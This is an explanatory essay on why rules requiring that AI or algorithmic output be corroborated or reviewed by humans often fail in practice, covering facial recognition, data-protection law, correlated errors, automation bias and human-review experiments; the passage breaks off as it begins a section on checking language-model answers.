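# Why requirements that AI output be corroborated often fail in practice

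## What corroboration rules require and where they came from

Many laws and official policies let a computer's output inform a serious decision about a person only if further evidence or human judgement supports it. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has such a rule for facial recognition, software that compares a face from a crime scene with a file of arrest photographs and returns possible matches. A match "does not establish probable cause to arrest or obtain a search warrant", according to *Facial Recognition*, the NYPD's question-and-answer page for the public. Probable cause is the degree of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. The match serves as a lead, and the detective must establish "with other corroborating evidence" that the person in the photograph committed the crime. In 2019 the department's examiners received 9,850 requests for a comparison and found 2,510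 possible matches, some of them in murder and rape cases.

Lawmakers, courts and agencies have written similar rules for credit, welfare benefits, child protection and criminal sentencing. They hope the added support will keep the machine's mistakes from doing harm. Whether it does depends heavily on what the rule counts as support.

### Three kinds of rule

The weakest requirement is a *sole-basis rule*, which forbids decisions based only on automated output. The best-known example is Article 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right against decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using data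 about people to evaluate or predict things about them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view, and contest the decision.

Article 22 does not specify what else the decision must rest on. A payslip or an interview would do, and on a literal reading so would an employee's signature. Lawyers also disagree about whether the article prohibits such decisions outright or only gives people a right they have to invoke. Djeffal (2020) observes in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* that this matters in practice, because an organisation that faces trouble only when someone complains may gamble that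 nobody will.

A *corroboration rule*, such as the NYPD's, requires evidence beyond the automated output before anyone acts on that output. If a detective studied the matched photograph for an hour and became convinced, the decision to arrest would no longer rest solely on the software, but the detective would still have no evidence apart from the match. The department's examiners already make this kind of visual comparison before they pass a candidate on, and the candidate is still only a lead.

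*Human-review rules* require a person to examine the case or make the decision, usually without requiring new evidence. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected many of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He quotes a Canadian directive under which "the final decision must be made by a human" for high-impact federal decisions, and a Washington State law under which high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition must be "subject to meaningful human review". The United Kingdom's replacement for Article 22, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 22A*, depends on "meaningful human involvement". The EU's AI Act also has human-oversight provisions.

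In practice one rule can combine these demands, and the reviewer may well be the person who finds the evidence. However, a reviewer who sees only the machine's score can add judgement but not evidence, so their review can satisfy a human-review rule without satisfying a corroboration rule.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The sole-basis rule began in France in the 1970s, when, according to Djeffal, automated decisions about people were more anticipated than practised. A news report had revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link all the state's data on each citizen through a single identifier, and the scandal led to legislation. A commission that studied the problem first recommended, in the *Rapport Tricot* (1975), that people should be able to know and criticise the data held on them and, as far as possible, the "intellectual models" computers used to process those data.

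The government's bill of August 1976 barred judicial and administrative decisions that assessed human behaviour if automated processing was their sole basis. Parliament extended this rule to private decisions in the definitive text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), which became law in January 1978. For courts, it dropped the word "sole", so a judge ruling on a person's behaviour could not use an automated profile of that person even as one consideration among several. A further article gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

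France therefore had two rules from the start. One banned any reliance on a profile, and a weaker one banned relying on a profile alone. European law adopted only the weaker ban, but the French parliament has kept the distinction. In April 2018 the rapporteur Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*, restated both bans in the personal data bill then before the National Assembly.

The United States arrived at a corroboration rule by a different route, through the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. The Act regulated the computerised comparison of records, which agencies use to find, for example, benefit recipients with undeclared income. Ortiz (2022) explains in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* that Congress wanted tighter administrative control of these programmes. An agency may not suspend, reduce or finally deny a benefit because of a match until one of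 its officers "has independently verified such information". The agency must also send the person a statement of its findings and then wait at least 30 days to give them time to contest it, unless public health or safety is at stake.

Congress also specified that verification requires "independent investigation and confirmation" of any information the agency means to use against the person. Where applicable, the officer must check the amount of the asset or income, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when. These details are well chosen, because a comparison of a benefit roll with bank records can correctly show that an account exists and still mislead, for instance if the recipient holds the money in trust for a relative.

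The word "independent" in the Act describes the investigation, and the Act has no test for whether the resulting evidence is independent of the match. An officer who phones the bank may hear the same misfiled record read back. Operating instructions of the Social Security Administration (1997) tell staff to verify all data from a match independently, but they allow an exception that does not appear in the 1988 text. The exception depends on a determination by the agency's own Data Integrity Board, the panel of senior officials that oversees its matching. This gave the agency, which paid for the checks, a way to avoid them.

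The European Commission's first proposal for a data protection directive, in 1990, followed the French wording closely and would have given people a right against any decision that had automatic processing "as its sole basis". The European Parliament and the Council added exceptions. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), the standard early commentary, reproduces the version that the EU adopted in 1995 as Article 15, which covered decisions "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive required every member state to have such a provision, which very few countries had before.

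During the drafting of the GDPR, the European Parliament tried to widen the rule. Under its 2014 text, profiling with significant effects "shall not be based solely or predominantly on automated processing" and had to include a human assessment, with an explanation of the decision. The words "or predominantly" would have covered the common case where a person signs off on a decision based mainly on a score, but they were dropped in negotiations between Parliament, Commission and Council. Article 22 as adopted is broader than the 1995 text in one respect, since it drops the condition about evaluating personal aspects, but it keeps "solely". Regulators and courts, including the EU's highest court in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, then had to decide how broadly to interpret that word.

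### Green's survey of 41 policies

By 2022 the European formula had spread widely. Green surveyed what policies around the world expect of the people who oversee government algorithms. He searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, followed up academic papers and news stories, and gathered manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States: the scores that judges use in criminal cases, and a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child neglect and abuse. He found 41 documents with some official mandate or guidance on human oversight, read each for its central principle, and identified three approaches.

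| Approach | Laws and bills | Policy guidance | Documents on US risk assessments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 10 | 41 |

The 20 documents that restrict "solely" automated decisions include the GDPR, national laws that implement it, and laws modelled on it elsewhere. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default. Brazil and Uganda permit them but require protections for the people affected. Twelve of the documents explicitly let a person ask for human intervention after the decision.

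In the documents on discretion, the safeguard is the freedom to *override* the machine by deciding differently. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and said staff should use their professional judgement and "override the computed risk as appropriate". The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing on similar grounds, because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them.

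The remaining seven documents go further and say that human involvement can be too superficial to count. They call for a reviewer who has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the system works, and considers all the relevant information. This is roughly the ideal of *meaningful human oversight*, in which a person has the competence, time, information and authority to change the outcome. Green found no precise definition of it in any of the seven.

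Green's counts call for some caution because he did not draw a random sample. He found ten of the 14 documents on discretion by looking for material on risk assessments that had already attracted controversy. The sample is also international, although *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites it for the claim that more than forty policies in the United States require human involvement. The finding in the column for laws and bills seems sturdier to me.

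Of the 23 texts that have or could gain legal force, 20 use the "solely" wording, and only two require human input to be meaningful.

None of the three approaches requires corroboration. The closest thing to such a requirement is guidance from two European regulators, who expect reviewers to weigh a recommendation alongside all other available information. Most of the policies in the survey rely on a person and let that person decide whether to look for other information.

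### What the drafters wanted, and what they feared

Crootof and colleagues, three US law professors, list nine roles that a human in an automated process might play, from correcting errors to adding friction. The most important aims for the rules described here are to catch mistakes, to respect the person the decision affects, and to make somebody responsible for the decision.

The NYPD's rule is mainly about mistakes. Respect for the person was prominent in the European Commission's reasons for its 1990 proposal, which Bygrave quotes. The Commission argued that people lose the capacity to influence powerful institutions if those institutions base decisions solely on a person's "data shadow". French legislators, according to Djeffal, feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though they conceded that human decisions were fallible too.

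A procedure can serve one of these aims without serving another. Holding a hearing treats a claimant with respect even if the official misses an error in the file. A signature makes the signer answerable, whether or not they checked anything. Catching errors is harder because the person's judgment or the evidence must be able to differ from the machine's output when that output is wrong. Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers add a human to compensate for an algorithm's weaknesses and overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together.

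The European Commission had anticipated one such problem. The explanatory memorandum to its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) warned, in a passage Bygrave also quotes, that a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight, thus abdicating his own responsibilities". A rule against decisions made without human involvement does not obviously stop a person who is involved from deferring to the computer.

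Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Green distinguishes errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which someone follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

*Anchoring* is the related tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees when forming one's own. It does not require special faith in computers, since a colleague's guess can have the same effect. A benefits officer who trusts the fraud score and never opens the file shows automation bias. Another officer may distrust the score and read the whole file, but still reach a judgement close to the score because they started from it. Instructions to be sceptical might help the first officer more than the second.

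### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes people ignore the rule. A detective who makes an arrest based only on a face match has broken the NYPD's policy, and a supervisor or defence lawyer can in principle see this from the file. The department states that no one "has ever been arrested solely based on a facial recognition search". Even if that is true, an innocent person could still go to jail because of a match supported by weak evidence.

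An organisation can also meet the rule with *nominal review*, formal human review that has no real chance of changing the result. Green argues that a sole-basis rule, read literally, allows this and may even encourage it, because adding a token reviewer takes the decision outside the law's restrictions. Bygrave, however, read the 1995 directive as treating a decision as solely automated if a person puts their name to it without actively assessing the machine's result. European regulators have since read the GDPR the same way, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office does not count "rubber-stamped" decisions as having human involvement.

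Bygrave's reading is the better one, since otherwise the rule would protect almost nobody. But it is hard to enforce, because a signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer thought about the output. One useful measure is the *follow rate*, the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer lets stand. Purely nominal review has a follow rate of 100 percent, but a high rate does not prove that the review was nominal, because conscientious reviewers may also miss most of the errors.

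The failure that is hardest to see happens when everyone complies in good faith but the supporting evidence is not independent. Evidence is *independent* here if its errors do not depend on whether the machine erred. An officer who phones the bank about an account filed under the wrong name may get a real confirmation, but the wrong name has misled both the computer and the bank clerk. Similarly, an examiner may compare two photographs after a face search. The software picks out people who resemble the suspect, so a wrong candidate is likely to be a lookalike, and the resemblance can mislead the examiner too. In both cases the file will contain the corroboration that the rule requires, so an auditor who checks only whether it is there will find nothing wrong.

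## When a second piece of evidence adds anything

A second piece of evidence protects against a mistake only if it would probably look different when the first piece is wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

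The prior odds describe how likely a claim was before the evidence, and the posterior odds describe how likely it is afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the prior odds by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example with two items. Suppose the odds that a defendant is guilty start at 1 to 1,000. Hair from the scene matches the defendant's hair colour, with a likelihood ratio of 40, and a DNA match has a ratio of 200. Multiplying everything gives odds of 8 to 1 in favour of guilt, or about 89 percent. This is correct only if hair colour has nothing to do with the DNA profile. In general, the ratio for the second item, E2, has to take the first item, E1, as given:

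P(E2 | E1, true) / P(E2 | E1, false)

The top line is the probability of seeing E2, given E1, if the claim is true, and the bottom line is the same probability if the claim is false. Suppose two security cameras point at the same spot. If one filmed a passer-by who merely looks like the defendant, the other very likely filmed the same passer-by. Once the first recording is in evidence, the second will almost certainly show a matching person whether or not it was the defendant, so both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1. The benefits officer's phone call to the bank adds equally little, because the bank reads back the misfiled record.

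People have gone to prison because courts accepted probabilities that had been multiplied as if they were independent. In the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, a mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a blonde woman, a ponytail, an interracial couple and a yellow convertible to get 1 in 12 million. But men with beards often have moustaches too, and California's supreme court reversed the conviction. In Britain, a paediatrician testified against Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by multiplying 1 in 8,543 by itself, which ignores any genetic or environmental cause the brothers shared. An appeal court eventually overturned her conviction.

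Two independent sources can still agree often. A good witness and a good face search will, because both respond to who committed the crime. Their independence depends on whether they still tend to agree when the search has found the wrong person.

### A witness and a lookalike

The numbers in this example are invented. A face search names the right person 70 percent of the time. The police then show a witness a *lineup*, in which the suspect appears among several people known to be innocent (the fillers). The witness picks the suspect 60 percent of the time if the suspect is the culprit, 30 percent if the suspect is innocent but closely resembles the culprit, and 5 percent if the suspect is innocent and has no close resemblance. The table covers 1,000 such searches, of which 700 name the right person and 300 the wrong one.

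| If the search is wrong, the suspect is | Culprits picked | Innocent people picked | Likelihood ratio of a pick | Probability that a picked suspect is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary innocent person | 420 | 15 | 12 | 97% |
| a lookalike | 420 | 90 | 2 | 82% |

With an ordinary suspect, the pick provides the support a corroboration rule is meant to secure, raising the probability from 70 to about 97 percent. With a lookalike, the pick raises it only to about 82 percent, and six times as many innocent people end up with both a match and an identification against them. The witness is equally honest and remembers equally well in both rows. If the resemblance were so close that witnesses picked the lookalike 60 percent of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 70 percent.

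A mistaken face search tends to produce the case in the second row, because it looks for people who resemble each other. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) contrasts such leads with fingerprints. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, investigators wrongly matched Ouhnane Daoud's fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. Similar fingerprints do not make two men look alike, so a witness who had seen Daoud would have had no particular reason to pick Mayfield from a lineup. A lineup is therefore a much better check on a fingerprint search than on a face search.

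The problem predates the software. Fitzgerald, a psychologist, also describes the case of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man whom a crime victim pointed out on the street. Four more victims then picked him from police lineups. Multiplying the ratios for the five identifications makes the evidence look overwhelming, but if Haynesworth resembled the real attacker, that resemblance could have misled all five victims.

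Large files of photographs are more likely to contain lookalikes. *The Importance of Knowing How a Person Became the Suspect*, by Lindsay, Bertrand and Smith, describes an experiment in which witnesses to a staged crime looked through several hundred photographs. About 95 percent picked at least one innocent person, and witnesses picked innocent people roughly eight times as often as they picked the "criminal". The three psychologists warn against putting a person found this way into a proper lineup and treating a new identification as independent.

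They also stress the prior odds. Suppose witnesses identify 90 percent of guilty suspects and 10 percent of innocent ones, which is better than laboratory studies usually find. If only 10 lineups in 100 contain the culprit, witnesses will make nine correct identifications and nine false ones, so an identified suspect is as likely to be innocent as guilty. Such low figures are plausible, since a field study of robbery cases in Houston estimated that only 35 percent of lineups contained the culprit. With a prior probability of 35 percent instead of 70, the invented witness in the table would raise the probability of guilt to 87 percent for an ordinary suspect but only 52 percent for a lookalike.

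Statisticians have also argued about whether searching a database weakens the match itself. In 2008 a search of 338,000 DNA profiles led to John Puckett, whose profile should occur in about 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men. An expert for the defence multiplied that frequency by the number of profiles, as a 1996 report by the US National Research Council recommended, and got a roughly one in three chance that the search would match somebody by coincidence. Critics reply that the search also ruled out everyone else in the database, so a single match is, if anything, slightly stronger evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the probability of guilt may still be lower in such a case, because nothing else pointed to the person beforehand.

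The critics have the stronger argument about DNA. Their reasoning is harder to apply to faces, because a face search ranks people by resemblance and does not firmly rule out those lower on the list. Whatever effect a larger photo database has on the strength of the match, it gives the software more chances to find a close lookalike, which makes a later lineup identification weaker evidence.

Some lawmakers have tried to require that corroborating evidence be independent. A 2024 Maryland law lets police establish probable cause with facial recognition only if "additional, independently obtained evidence" supports the result. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, urged the state police to declare that a lineup held after a face search doesn't qualify, since the suspect's photograph will probably look far more like the culprit than the other photographs do. The group is an advocate,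 but probability supports its argument. A detective can obtain a lineup pick independently, without using the software in the lineup, and the pick can still be wrong for the same reason as the match. Evidence on policing is needed to show how often this happens in real investigations.

### A reviewer who lets errors stand

The same reasoning applies when the second source is a person reviewing the machine's output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine errs in 5 percent of cases. Among 1,000 cases there are 50 errors. A reviewer with a follow rate of 20 percent lets ten of them stand, so 1 percent of all cases go wrong unnoticed. At a follow rate of 80 percent, 40 errors stand, or 4 percent of all cases. Both offices can truthfully report that a person reviewed every decision. (Neither figure counts the correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes, which can cancel the benefit.)

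If a machine gets 5 percent of cases wrong, a reviewer who gets 10 percent wrong when working alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, will also get about 10 percent of the machine's errors wrong. Both will then be wrong on only 0.5 percent of all cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same two error rates for a pair of AI models. If the weaker model repeats every mistake of the better one, the shared error is 5 percent, ten times as high, although each model is as accurate as before.

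Their formula for the probability that both sources are wrong works for people too:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The first term is the rate at which both sources would be wrong by chance alone. With error rates of 5 and 10 percent, the formula gives 0.5 percent plus ρ times about 6.5 percent. A correlation of 0.08 doubles the shared errors to 1 percent, and one of 0.54 raises them to 4 percent. When both sources are fairly accurate, even slight dependence removes much of the protection the second appears to give.

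### Where dependence comes from

Shared data is the simplest cause, as with the misfiled bank record. Two AI models can share data less visibly, through their training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from one developer, or built on the same base architecture, make the same mistakes more often.

The machine can also select what the second source judges, as the face search does when it presents a witness with a lookalike. A fraud system would have a similar effect if it showed an official only the transactions that raised the score. Every page the official read would be accurate, but the innocent explanation might be on a page the system left out.

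Knowing the machine's answer also exposes a reviewer to automation bias and anchoring, even if they have access to better information than the machine had.

Finally, one reviewer may know what another concluded. Fitzgerald describes the usual procedure for a face search, in which an examiner goes through the software's candidates and a verifier checks the examiner's choice. In his checklist for assessing such cases, he asks whether the two reviewers were blind to each other's decisions. If the verifier knew the examiner's decision, a file that lists the software, an examiner and a verifier may contain little more than one opinion.

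These causes need different remedies. Hiding the machine's answer stops a reviewer from copying it. But a witness who has never heard of the face search will still be looking at a lookalike, and an officer who has never seen the computer match will still get the misfiled record from the bank. Forensic statisticians therefore try to map the connections between items of evidence before they calculate. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which items depend on which others, so that a calculation does not count a shared source twice.

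Evidence can also be independent and still weak. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an eyewitness reports seeing the suspect near the scene with probability 0.7 if the suspect is the murderer and 0.4 if not, a likelihood ratio of only 1.75. After a blood-type match has brought the probability of guilt to 14 percent, the witness's independent report raises it to 22 percent.

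### How to measure it

Two accurate sources agree most of the time, so counting how often they agree is not enough to show whether the second adds anything. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and finds that the remaining similarity rises as models become more capable.

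Where the right answers are known, one can also compare how often both sources are wrong with the product of their error rates, which is the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) did this for two AI agents on 82,332 test cases. Each was wrong about 19 or 20 percent of the time. Unrelated errors would have coincided in 3.8 percent of cases, but both agents were wrong in 13.4 percent. When the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong about 69 percent of the time. More than half of the combined system's errors came in cases where the agents agreed, so sending only disagreements to a person would have missed those errors.

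Adding more models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. It concludes that asking all three is only marginally more informative than asking one. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one of their tests, but reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. The individual models' error rates also mattered, and a more independent checker can be less accurate.

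All these figures describe pairs of machines. A human reviewer may have less in common with a machine than another machine does, but unlike the agents in a test, the reviewer has usually seen the machine's answer. A correlation between the two could reflect this influence or the fact that some cases are hard for everyone. Separating these explanations requires giving the same cases to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and showing the machine's output to only one group.

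Suppose the decisions are yes or no, and reviewers who do not see the machine's output are wrong in 5 percent of the cases the machine got right and 15 percent of those it got wrong. The ten-point gap comes from shared data or difficult cases. If reviewers who see the output are wrong in 60 percent of the cases the machine got wrong, the additional 45 points come from seeing the output. These numbers are invented too, but an organisation could find its own by running the comparison on old cases whose outcome it has since established. If both groups read only the material the machine picked out, the test would miss the effect of that selection, so some reviewers would need the whole file.

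## How seeing a machine's answer changes human judgement

A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer might examine the evidence less carefully, or might examine it just as carefully but accept weaker evidence. Urging reviewers to pay attention would help only with the first problem. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment that distinguishes between the two.

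Researchers gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with twelve pairs of similar-looking faces and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale that ran from absolute certainty that the people were different, through "I am not sure", to absolute certainty that they were the same. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people". The researchers told some of these volunteers that a computer had made the decisions and told the rest that a human had. Every pair had the "same" label in half of the labelled booklets and the "different" label in the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

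### Sensitivity and threshold

Howard and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. In this model, each pair of faces gives the viewer an impression of similarity. Pairs that show one person usually give a stronger impression than pairs that show two, but the ranges overlap, so some errors are unavoidable. The viewer answers "same" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity* measures how well the viewer can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the *threshold*, also called the criterion, is the amount of resemblance the viewer demands. Both follow from the hit rate H, which is the share of same-person pairs judged "same", and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of different-person pairs judged "same":

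sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Distraction would lower a viewer's d′, while becoming easier to convince but looking just as hard would lower c and leave d′ unchanged.

| Label shown | H | F | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c | Likelihood ratio of a "same" judgement (H ÷ F) |
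|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 | 3.9 |

The volunteers clearly needed less resemblance to judge two faces a match when the pair was labelled "same", and more when it was labelled "different". They could still tell faces apart about as well as before, with any differences in sensitivity within the margin of error. This counts against an earlier suggestion by the psychologists Fysh and Bindemann that such labels draw attention away from the faces.

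In Howard and colleagues' study, the labels moved answers by an average of 0.39 of a step on the answer scale, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the twelve face pairs. They summarise the effect as a shift of one full step, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match, but that holds only near the middle of the scale.

The label had about the same effect whether it was attributed to a computer or a human. Changing it from "different" to "same" raised false alarms by 8.7 percentage points when it was attributed to a computer and by 8.3 when it was attributed to a human, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18 percent) than distrusted a computer's (8 percent). This looks more like anchoring than special trust in machines.

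The last column of the table applies the formula for a second piece of evidence given the first. A "same" judgement has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 if the reviewer saw no label, and about 2.9 if the reviewer had already seen "same". The reviewer's agreement still adds evidence in the second case, but less than it appears to. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models forensic examiners in the same way and notes that the balance between false identifications and false exclusions depends on where they set their thresholds. A court that hears only the word "match" cannot tell what threshold the examiner used.

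### Giving up a right answer

Howard's volunteers saw the label together with the faces, so we don't know what each of them would have answered without it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) recorded each participant's answer before and after seeing the machine's. The 129 participants compared 78 pairs of faces, each shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again without another look at the faces. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. They had placed its six errors on pairs that a real program found difficult.

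Seeing the system's verdict raised participants' overall accuracy from 65.3 percent to 78.9 percent, but lowered it on the pairs that the system got wrong. For those pairs, Hua and colleagues report relative falls in accuracy of 44 percent when pairs were shown for 2 seconds, 45 percent for 5 seconds and 31 percent for 10 seconds. In 138 of 774 cases, someone abandoned a correct answer to agree with the system's error. Together these figures imply that participants were right on roughly 44 percent of the system's errors before they saw its verdict and roughly 26 percent afterwards.

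Participants therefore agreed with the software's mistakes about 74 percent of the time, but deference explains only part of this. In about 56 percent of cases, they had already made the same mistake on their own, probably because pairs that are hard for the software tend to be hard for people too. Seeing the software's verdict added another 18 percentage points.

Participants were also poor at telling good advice from bad. The same counts imply that they switched about half the time when the system contradicted a wrong answer, and about 40 percent of the time when it contradicted a right one. Whether they switched depended far more on their own confidence than on whether the system was correct. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's verdict on 30 percent of trials where it was right and 33 percent where it was wrong. For people who had felt definite, the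 figure was 6.7 percent in both cases. This may be partly because participants could no longer see the faces and had little except their confidence to go on. A reviewer who can look at the original material again might do better.

Time pressure made people switch answers more often, on 17.7 percent of all trials with a viewing time of 2 seconds and 14.8 percent with 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues had also expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to test this reliably. Participants committed to their own answer first, as in judgement-first review, but still sometimes abandoned it.

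### Masked faces and rare impostors

People rely more on the label when they can see less of the face. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier test with 150 people and, for some of them, digitally added a mask to one face in every pair. The threshold differed between the two labels by 0.21 without masks, almost the same as before, and by 0.45 with them. With masks, participants accepted 33 percent of different-person pairs labelled "same", against 13 percent of those labelled "different", and a "same" judgement that followed a "same" label had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8.

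The masks cut accuracy from around 80 percent to between 63 and 70 percent, yet participants reported the same average confidence as people who saw whole faces. They apparently did not notice how much of their confidence came from the label. This lack of awareness is a problem for any procedure that relies on reviewers to report when they are unsure.

A second experiment showed 497 people an accuracy figure for the algorithm beside each masked pair. The difference in threshold was 0.25 for people who read that the algorithm was 95 percent accurate and 0.16 for people who read 65 percent. Both are well below 0.45, which suggests that reminding reviewers of the machine's errors helps, although the comparison is between two separate experiments. The effect persisted even at 65 percent, roughly the participants' own accuracy.

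In most of these tests, half the pairs of faces are mismatches, but very few travellers carry someone else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people missed about a quarter of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when a tenth were. The paper's own test had 16 mismatches among 160 pairs and showed participants the real output of a system that got every pair right. Participants knew the system was more than 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests, but every one of them overruled it at least once, so none scored 100 percent.

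Some participants saw the system's similarity score, while others saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved equally at telling the pairs apart, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", even before seeing the verdict on a pair. A third group, which never saw any output from the system, was about as inclined to answer "match" as the verdict-only group. The rarity of mismatches may therefore be enough to explain this tendency, and the scores seem to have counteracted it by showing which matches were close calls. The experiment cannot show how many of the system's errors people would catch, because the system made none.

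### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

All of these participants were members of the public, but Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested 23 working fingerprint examiners who did not know they were in a study. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) searches a database for prints that resemble a mark from a crime scene and returns a ranked list of candidates, and an examiner then compares the mark with each one. The researchers inserted 160 marks into each examiner's ordinary casework, with lists of 10 or 20 candidates. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons.

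A matching print's rank had little overall effect on how often the examiners missed it. They missed it in 26 percent of cases both when it was at the top of the list and when it was at the bottom, and slightly more often when it was in between. Rank did affect how they worked. They spent longest on the top candidate, and when they made a comparison quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down. Separate experiments that altered the system's numerical scores found no effect on the examiners' decisions.

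The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly among the first candidates on the list. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, all four false identifications were of prints ranked above it. Dror and Wertheim attribute this pattern to rank, but prints near the top also had the highest similarity scores from the software, so resemblance alone could explain some of it. They add that 37 of the 49 may have been clerical errors, because the examiner had reported more than one identification in a list that could contain only one true match.

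These results are more reassuring than later summaries suggest. The study found that examiners more often made false identifications of prints at the top of the list, but rank made no overall difference to how often they recognised a true match. Yet Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe the examiners as more often identifying whichever print was at the top, whether or not it matched.

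Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment also had mixed results. They showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as the most similar to the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest. But when they had to name the culprit, they chose the three candidates equally often. In a second task, a made-up criminal record did affect whom they picked. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police fingerprint service that is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list. Dror and Wertheim's results suggest that shuffling the list would be more useful than hiding the scores.

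### Checking a language model's answers

A reviewer of a face match has only the two images, but someone checking a written answer can question the system or look things up, which is closer to what a corroboration rule requires. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods.

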